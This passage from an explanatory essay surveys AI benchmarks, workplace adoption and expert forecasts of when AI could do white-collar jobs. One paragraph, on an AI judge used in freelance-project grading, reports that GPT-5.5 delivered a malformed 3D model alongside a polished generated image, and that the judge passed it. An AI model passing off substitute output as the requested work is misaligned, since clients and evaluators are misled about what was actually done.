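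Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. The foundation believes that leading models were trained, intentionally or not, on many puzzles like those in its earlier tests. For example, a version of Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour names for the numbers in an ARC puzzle, although nobody had given it the code. Astra came out almost six months after the public games. It couldn't have memorised the private games, which the foundation deliberately made different from the public ones, but its score doesn't show how much it had been trained on games of this general type.

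### What Astra did, and why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

With OpenAI's system, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a human. The organization had expected AI systems to need far more trial and error than people, even when they succeeded. Astra also kept notes in a shorthand it invented, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which recorded a planned sequence of moves for two coloured mechanisms.

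This is awkward for Larson, because winning requires a player to notice something puzzling, guess a rule that would explain it, and test the guess. That looks very much like abduction. He could answer that each game is still a closed world with fixed rules, where choosing among possible explanations is much easier than on a street in Manhattan.

ARC Prize gives a similar reason for not calling Astra AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in its test have a narrow format, fixed rules and levels with a definite end, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. When the foundation launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, however, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived, according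 to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Astra's result is much better evidence of transfer than any result from Deep Blue to AlphaZero. A single program learned dozens of unfamiliar games as it played them, without retraining, whereas AlphaZero needed a new network and millions of practice games for each one. The result also counts against the idea that models can reason only about what they already know. But it is evidence only of transfer from one game to another. If the ability extended to all other tasks, Astra should have improved at those too.

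When Astra was released, outside tests did not find that its gains on ARC-AGI-3 extended to general ability. The firm Artificial Analysis combines results from many benchmarks in a single index. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on it, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times as high. No one could have predicted both results from a single measure of capability. Astra made up fewer facts than its predecessor and did better on some long assignments, but it did worse on a test of tasks from 44 occupations.

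## How much white-collar work AI systems do now

Those 44 occupations come from GDPval, a benchmark made from the kind of work people are paid to do. Several groups now test AI systems on such work, and the results differ widely. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on GDPval but about 6% on a collection of freelance projects.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of America's GDP. In each sector they chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages, and asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, each taking an expert seven hours on average. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe one task in which an account manager at a medical equipment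 manufacturer has to draw up a quote for a customer from a price list and look up the World Health Organization standards it must meet.

A grader from the same occupation sees the request and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a professional and one by a model. The grader typically takes more than an hour to decide which is better or that they are equally good. The model's score is the share of comparisons that it wins or ties. Because ties count towards the score, a model as good as the professional would score above 50%. If they tied a fifth of the time, for example, each would win 40% of the comparisons and the model would score 60%.

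The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, below the professionals. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). That is well above what a model equal to the professionals would score, unless ties had become far more common than in February, when they made up 14% to 21% of the leading models' results. For later models, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports only GDPval-AA, an outside version of the test that compares models with one another, not with people.

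Human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. They could sometimes tell which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally named itself. Neat formatting also helped the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) notes that PDFs, spreadsheets and similar files made up over 80% of the work, and that models like Claude Opus 4.1 lagged far behind people when the answer was plain text. The score also gives every loss the same weight, so a quote with an ugly layout counts the same as one with a price ten times too low, even though only the wrong price could ruin the supplier.

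GDPval leaves out a lot of what makes office work difficult. The prompt contains all the information needed for the task, and the model answers once, without clarifying questions or feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. When they gave a model less context, its work got worse. In a GDPval task about the data-centre company's contract with the town, the model would receive the contract and write a memo on how to report it, but a real accountant might first have to find out that a colleague had signed it.

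### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 complete projects that someone has already paid for, or work very like them. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected them, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes a brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the freelancer delivered. In one, a customer wants a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different stone. In another, a tree-care firm wants a one-minute cartoon advertisement to go with a recorded voice. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

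For each project, three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether it passes. To pass, the work must meet the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and be good enough for a reasonable client to accept. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* appeared in October 2025, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%. The index lists what went wrong in the failed projects, some of which had more than one fault. About 46% were of poor quality, including drawings that looked like a child's, and about 36% were incomplete. In roughly 15%, the parts didn't match. For example, the design of a house changed from one view to the next.

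Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, or 38 of the 240 projects. Opus 4.8 got 8.3% and GPT-5.5 got 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a figure from before evaluators had judged every project. Scale Labs' ranking has no result for GPT-6 Astra.

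Better working conditions may account for some of the increase. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. But more time and software can't explain most of the rise, because Opus 4.5 already had much better conditions than the first agents and scored only about 4%.

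The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It had adjusted the judge to match people's verdicts on older AI models, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. One of those projects required pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model and an attractive picture made with an image generator instead. To notice this, an evaluator has to open the 3D model in the right program, which current agents are bad at. AI judges may therefore score the newest systems too generously.

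### Why the two scores are so far apart

Brand and Burnham compared these tests with a third, APEX-Agents, which covers three highly paid office professions:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly research and writing | Investment banking, management consulting, corporate law | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
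| Files supplied | Only the necessary ones | Many irrelevant ones as well | Only the necessary ones |
| Judged by | Experts, against a professional's work | An AI system, against a list of required facts | Experts, against a professional's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The Center for AI Safety found that an agent's chance of success on the freelance projects didn't fall as the human working time rose. The lower scores are therefore probably not explained by the projects' length, even though they take people about four times as long as the GDPval tasks. Models finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, and they failed at things a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down the notes of a recorded tune.

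The kind of output matters more. Language models do best when the result is text or a spreadsheet. Agents are much weaker at making a cartoon advertisement, which requires them to watch the video, notice when the lips are out of sync with the voice, and fix this in a program designed for human eyes and hands. There were hints of the same weakness in GDPval, where 86% of GPT-5's slide presentations had serious formatting errors, and 64% still did after the researchers told it to inspect its work.

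APEX-Agents suggests that pictures and sound are not the whole explanation. Its tasks are ordinary two-hour pieces of work for bankers, consultants and lawyers, yet the best agent scored 30%. An agent has to find the relevant documents among those of unrelated clients, as a new employee would. The tasks were also revised to make them harder for AI models, so the 30% probably understates how well agents would do with a typical two hours of a consultant's work.

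GDPval and the Remote Labor Index each cover only part of white-collar work, so neither 85% nor 16% is the share of it that AI systems can do. GDPval includes only tasks that someone could describe fully in a prompt. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or waiting for results, as well as back-end programming, which produces nothing to look at. The prediction covers both accountants, whose work is more like the tasks in GDPval, and architects, whose work is more like the projects in the index. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI systems with near-perfect scores would change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time assigning and checking them.

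### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each one takes them. Then it has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task, t is the time a skilled person needs for it, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable.

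In January 2026 METR listed a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview of "at least 16 hours" at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, those two figures give a β of about 0.84. The model would then have a 95% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person about half an hour, a 91% chance at one that takes an hour, and a 32% chance at one that takes a 40-hour week. An employer who can easily check the results may accept a 50% success rate, but one who can't would have to limit the model to much shorter tasks.

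The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can keep working, and a model may finish a 16-hour task in one hour. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the length at which its success rate falls to half is close to or beyond the longest lengths tested, so a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed 73.1% of the tasks in an internal programming test, where the estimated median task takes a person 20 hours. That supports the idea that horizons in programming have passed 16 hours, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks.

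A time horizon measured on programming tasks is also a poor guide to other work. The curve assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines, but the Center for AI Safety found that this doesn't hold for its freelance projects. Even within programming, the people METR timed were skilled but new to the project. METR's original 2025 study found that such newcomers took several times as long as a project's maintainers to fix the same problems. Most white-collar workers are not newcomers, and a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might take only an afternoon for someone who has worked on the project for years.

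Progress on written work looks broad as well as fast. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI systems' work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found mostly gradual improvement across many tasks, with little sign that systems suddenly master a few at a time. But the study included only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so its result doesn't cover the work in the Remote Labor Index that is hardest for agents.

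### Operating a computer

Much office work consists of moving between programs, for instance to copy figures from an email into a spreadsheet and then fill in a form on a website. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can do this with a screen, mouse and keyboard. Its 108 tasks are complete professional workflows across several applications, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

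On METR's curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 1.6-hour task about 88% of the time. Yet systems that can do long programming tasks fail at most desktop workflows that a clerk would finish in a morning, though the figures for the two kinds of task may come from different models.

Later scores look much higher, partly because they measure something else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6%, but this score includes partial credit and covers a subset of the tasks that needs no internet access. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes a system for such tasks, full completion counts only the tasks on which an agent gets a perfect score, while partial credit averages the scores on all of them. If each task has ten requirements and an agent always meets nine, its partial score is 90% and its full completion rate is zero. We can therefore conclude only that Astra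 fully completed at most 72.6% of those tasks, and we can't tell from its score how much agents have improved since the 20.6%.

The more useful measure depends on the work. If an agent prepares nine of ten slides correctly, a person can easily make the last one. If it fills in nine of ten boxes on a customs form correctly and gets the last one wrong, the goods may stay at the port, and someone has to check every box to find the error.

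### Open-ended research

The tests so far all specify what the agent should produce. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked them to investigate. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors judged the results.

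The agents did all the engineering without human help, which would once have been the harder part for a machine. But they made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both papers. The main agents used Opus 4.8. Another attempt at one of the papers used GPT-5.6 Sol and had a similar outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to another approach. Nobody gave the same six days to human researchers from outside the two teams, many of whom might also have failed. Still, researchers judging work on their own paper's question are better placed than most reviewers to notice when an experiment misses the point, and the agents did not struggle with any technical step that a benchmark would normally test.

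Agents do better at research when there is a clear score. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that METR had six models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People in the contest have made improvements of about 1%, at an estimated cost of $2,500 each. With up to $10,000 of computing each, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no progress, but the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the record by 1% to 1.5%. METR estimated that it could spend a few thousand dollars on either of these two newer models before a person became better value. The contest lets an agent measure its progress after each attempt, but research on an open question also requires deciding what would count as progress.

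### What has changed in workplaces

AI agents are more capable in programming than in any other profession, and programmers have adopted them quickly. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang estimated in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise by as much.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which is an increase of 180%. The time for a release falls from 1 to

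0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

and a team can make 1/0.77, or about 1.3, times as many releases. The remaining time goes on work such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and finding out why a customer's copy crashes. The 36% is made up to fit the result, and extra activity isn't the same as extra speed, but the calculation shows why a very large gain in one task can produce a modest gain in the whole job.

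Most other businesses have gone less far. In July 2026 about 22% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. A firm counts as a user whether it has automated its billing or has one employee who drafts emails with a chatbot. Individuals have adopted AI faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, sooner than the personal computer or the internet did. Many people therefore use these systems even though their employers have not reorganised any work around them.

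### Freelancers, lay-offs and young workers

AI should affect freelancers early, because a client who no longer needs one can stop posting jobs. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, job history and client ratings also became less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to treat freelancers in these categories as more interchangeable than before.

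Raw counts of job postings look worse. According to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Upwork postings in 2025 fell by 32% for writing and 20% for translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3% and the market as a whole by 19.1%, so the drop in entry-level work can't all be due to AI taking over the simplest tasks.

New kinds of work have also appeared. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study done with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours than other projects, a conclusion that benefits both companies. Huxiu reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while average income per contract fell by 13%. These findings are compatible, since such projects can pay more than other work but less than they did a year ago.

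Lay-offs are harder to interpret. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. This is a small part of the total, because American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Some companies may have kept quiet about AI's role, and others may have blamed it for cuts they would have made anyway.

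The most disputed evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University use payroll records to compare workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers in general. One explanation is that AI systems now do the simple tasks firms used to give beginners, while experienced workers still supply knowledge the systems lack.

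Critics point to other possible causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many young people in exposed jobs, cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Advertisements for software jobs had started falling months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours up to the end of 2024, though that was before capable agents existed. The longer the American gap persists, the less the events of 2022 can explain it, but payroll records alone can't show which tasks machines have taken over. Even if AI caused the whole gap, that wouldn't show that a machine can do a junior's whole job, because a firm can also hire fewer juniors when AI helps its senior staff work faster.

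### Missing abilities or slow adoption

AI systems that beat professionals at GDPval tasks have replaced few of them. This may be because the systems still lack abilities that jobs require, or because employers are slow to use the abilities the systems have.

Patwardhan and colleagues cite electricity, aeroplanes and computers as technologies that took years or decades to spread through the economy. Early factories ran all their machines from one steam engine, through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts gained little. The big gains came decades later, after factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. A law firm that uses AI to draft contracts, but still bills by the hour and has a partner read every line, may likewise gain little until it reorganises its work.

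This could explain much of the gap in work that resembles GDPval, but it can't explain the test results. Fable 5 failed to complete the other 84% of the freelance projects, and the research agents failed to answer their questions, because the systems weren't good enough, not because regulators or cautious managers stopped them.

One ability AI systems lack is learning on the job. A language model's weights normally don't change while it works, so whatever it learns about a company has to be in its notes or context. OpenAI says that summarising a long record can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed, and that Astra can search its older records instead. That may be enough for a project of several weeks, but nobody has shown that it can match what a manager knows about her firm after ten years.

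Reliability is also a problem, because a worker who is right 80% of the time needs a supervisor. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed a setup where an expert tries the model, reviews the result and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. This saved time and money on average, but it still requires an expert. Agents also often lack context, which makes both problems worse. For example, a manager knows which customer's complaint to take seriously, but an agent without that knowledge can do careful work on the wrong one.

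Adoption and ability also affect each other. A firm that won't give an agent access to its files can't find out whether the agent would learn from them, but the firm has good reason to refuse access if the agent makes unpredictable mistakes.

AI companies are a useful test because they have early access to the best models and strong incentives to use them. By April 2026, more than 85% of OpenAI's staff used its agent Codex every week. Its finance team used the agent to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks earlier than the year before. Its communications team tested an agent that could handle low-risk speaking requests by itself, while people still reviewed the riskier ones. OpenAI chose these examples to advertise a product, and in both of them the agent took over only part of a person's job.

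## What experts and forecasters predict

No AI system can do every white-collar job yet. Several organisations have asked researchers and experienced forecasters when they expect one to. The answers range from next year to the next century, partly because the respondents disagree and partly because the questions differ.

### The panel closest to the prediction

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked both groups about AGI using the definition closest to the prediction, which requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the work of every mainly non-physical occupation.

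The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so to get an overall chance we have to multiply. For 2050 the calculation is

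0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

and the other years work the same way:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The remaining 20% is the chance that the panel won't recognise any system as AGI this century. If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. These answers imply that AGI is more likely not to have arrived by 2050, so a headline saying that experts expect it by then would be misleading.

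The calculation is only approximate because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose a panel has three members. One gives a 90% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Another gives 80% and 20%. The third gives 30% and 90%, thinking that current methods will either succeed soon or fail for good. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each member's two answers gives chances of 45%, 16% and 27% for AGI by 2050, and the median of those is 27%.

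The panellists were also predicting when the panel will agree, which may differ from when machines meet the standard. The panel might take years to agree about a system that already met it, or might agree too soon about one that was impressive but fell short. The institute misreported the answers to a similar question in an earlier survey. It asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, and reported the answers as if they were the chances of each description coming true. But expecting 23% of the panel to choose "rapid progress" is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids that mistake because it asks for a probability.

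*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report on its first three surveys, cites research showing that the superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of forecasting geopolitics. Most of those questions were settled within about a year, and nobody has a comparable record for questions that take decades. According to the same report, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which is careful for a questionnaire but a short time for working out the future of a technology.

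### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 56 years

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main dates, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each survey.

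| Answers from | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI (every task) | 50% chance of full automation of labour (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Forecasts put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024. Almost all the questions in 2023 were identical to the earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording doesn't explain the drop.

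AI Impacts produces these dates by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. Another method can give a noticeably different date. In the 2016 survey, the median individual answer for full automation was 100 years, but the averaged curve gave about 120 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

The wording of the question matters much more. People asked about occupations gave dates 56 years later than people asked about tasks. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same opinions. Before giving a date for the automation of all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants, AI researchers and a job they expected to be among the last automated, which probably made full automation seem further off.

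The answers are hard to reconcile. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every occupation too, unless some part of an occupation isn't a task. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks what the respondents think will happen in the decades between the date for tasks and the date for occupations, when machines would already be doing AI research better and more cheaply than people. He suspects that they haven't thought it through. In its *FAQ* on the surveys, AI Impacts defends its results on the risk of human extinction by pointing out that differently worded questions got similar answers. That defense wouldn't work for the arrival dates, which differ by decades depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations.

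The wording about occupations sounds more like "any white-collar job", and it usefully makes people think about whole jobs. But it also covers surgeons and roofers, and it requires machines to be better and cheaper than people. Full automation is therefore harder to achieve than the prediction, and so is HLMI, taken literally. A consistent forecaster would date the prediction no later than either event, so someone who expects full automation in 2098 should expect the prediction to come true by then. The respondents as a group weren't consistent, so the most we can say is that even their pessimistic answers make the prediction slightly more likely than not. This is new, because the date for full automation fell after 2100 in every earlier survey.

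Both questions also told respondents to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. That excludes events such as a world war and, arguably, an international agreement to stop building more capable systems. The actual chance of arrival must therefore be somewhat lower than the chance without disruption. An agreement to stop would have some support. In Portfolio's account, 34% of the researchers in the 2024 survey said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly over the next five years, and an equal share preferred faster development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

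An older survey used wording closer to the prediction than either of AI Impacts' questions. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The experts answered before AlphaGo, the transformer and ChatGPT, yet their dates are close to those the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave in 2026. They may have judged the pace of progress well, or "about 2050" may simply be what people say when they expect something in their children's lifetime and can't be more exact.

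### Who answers these surveys

For the latest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It got 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people invited by mistake.

With a response rate that low, the people who didn't answer could easily change the result. Suppose half of the respondents expect HLMI by 2042, but only 40% of the others do. The true share among everyone invited would be

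0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.41

or 41%, and a larger sample with the same response rate would be just as misleading. People who find the future of AI exciting or frightening may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in the 2023 survey, where about 15% responded, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about such things as country and seniority, but it can't show whether people with the same background and different opinions were equally willing to respond. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of the 2023 results, one reader argued that the low rate doesn't seriously undermine the main conclusions. That seems right for a conclusion such as "many researchers expect HLMI within a few decades", though less so for a particular year.

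The AI Impacts sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it was drawn from. These researchers tend to expect earlier dates. They have seen unreleased models, which may make their forecasts better informed, but they also own shares in the companies, which may bias them. Whether under-representing them makes the survey better or worse depends on which influence is stronger.

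AI Impacts also changed where it found respondents, from two venues in the first surveys to six from 2023, so part of the sudden shift to earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 may come from asking different people. But the next survey also used six venues, and the date for HLMI still came five years closer. The respondents of December 2024 had not seen the models that later mastered ARC-AGI-2, so their forecasts may already be out of date.

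### Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and be scored for accuracy, give much earlier dates. In late July 2026, their median date was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

Metaculus defines its questions precisely so that it can settle them. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, answer at least 90% of a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and explore all of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The question about general AI requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert-level probing, score highly in a broad set of academic subjects, solve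 programming problems like those used in job interviews, and direct a robot to assemble a detailed model car from the car's instructions.

Neither list requires a system to do a job. A system could meet every condition in the longer list and still be unable to learn a firm's unwritten habits. The same list would exclude a system that did accounting perfectly but had no robot. The 2032 date is therefore evidence that forecasters expect rapid progress across a wide range of abilities, but it isn't a forecast for white-collar work. People who choose to forecast AI on a website are also likely to be unusually interested in it, and the same may be true of people who answer surveys.

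### Those who expect it within a few years

The earliest dates come mostly from people who build AI systems. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said that AI would perform most professional tasks as well as humans within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. He mentioned lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and pointed to programmers, many of whom had recently begun to leave most of their coding to AI.

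Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar argument about programming. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January he expected AI to handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months. By then, the head of Anthropic's coding product was already saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. The article describes the reasoning behind such forecasts as a loop in which coding agents speed up research, the research produces better models, and those models make better coding agents. According to *Why smart people make weak arguments*, Amodei also predicts that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. In Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*, Anthropic researcher Tao Lin says he personally expects systems at least as good as the best human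 expert in almost every field, including film-making and politics, around the end of 2027.

Suleyman's prediction covers most tasks and Amodei's covers half of entry-level jobs, so both could be right even if computers remained unable to do some white-collar jobs for a long time. Both could also be wrong about the dates without making it less likely that computers will be able to do every white-collar job by 2100. Of these forecasts, only Lin's comes close to covering every white-collar job.

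The argument from programming is persuasive for programming itself, but extending it to a manager or an auditor requires assuming either that the same methods will work for their jobs or that automated research will soon discover better ones. These methods have worked less well where nobody can check the result quickly, as the rejected papers by research agents showed. If later agents succeed at such research, the loop of AI improving AI could be very powerful, but that success, the most important step in the loop, is still a forecast.

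### Those who expect it to take longer

Andrej Karpathy, who helped to found OpenAI and later ran Tesla's self-driving programme, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He thinks agents lack several things an employee has, including the ability to remember what they learn on the job. In his experience with self-driving cars, building a demonstration that works 90% of the time takes about as much work as then getting from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%. If this holds for office work, about two-thirds of the work remains when an agent that needs to be right 99.9% of the time reaches 90%.

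Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist, says that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the nerves from the eyes carry about 2 million bytes a second. The child has therefore taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

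which is roughly as much as all the text that a large language model learns from. LeCun infers that text is too small a part of experience to teach a machine how the world works, and he wants to train systems to predict what will happen in it instead. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of what a child sees is repetitive, and people blind from birth grow up to be competent lawyers. But LeCun doesn't think human-level AI is impossible or centuries away. In 2024 he said that building it by other means might take a decade.

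Gary Marcus, a psychologist, has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable because they approximate patterns instead of reasoning with explicit rules, and that they need to be combined with older, symbolic methods. In September 2026 he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten specified tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus will pay $2,000 if he loses and receive $20,000 if he wins. Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even, so he was either very confident or willing to lose money to make his point.

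For a book published in 2018, Martin Ford asked leading AI researchers for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. The 18 people who gave a year averaged 2099. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200. Brooks thinks that people mistake a machine's performance on one task for broader competence. When a person can label a photograph of people playing frisbee, we rightly assume that they also know how big a frisbee is and whether it is edible, but he says we are wrong to assume the same of a machine. The studies of inconsistent concepts partly support his view, though current chatbots can answer both questions about the frisbee.

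Among these sceptics, only Brooks gives a date after 2100. Karpathy and LeCun are known for doubting the industry's claims, but their timelines are about a decade longer than Amodei's, and both would expect machines to reach human level long before 2100. Marcus objects to the current method, but his position allows for a better one. The public argument is mostly about the next ten years, which can make experts seem more divided about 2100 than they are.

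Some scepticism is about AI's effect on employment rather than its ability. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he takes seriously the possibility that AI will begin to improve itself. He expects future jobs to be radically different from today's. His view is compatible with a machine being able to do any of today's office jobs while people do different ones.

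### Interests and moods

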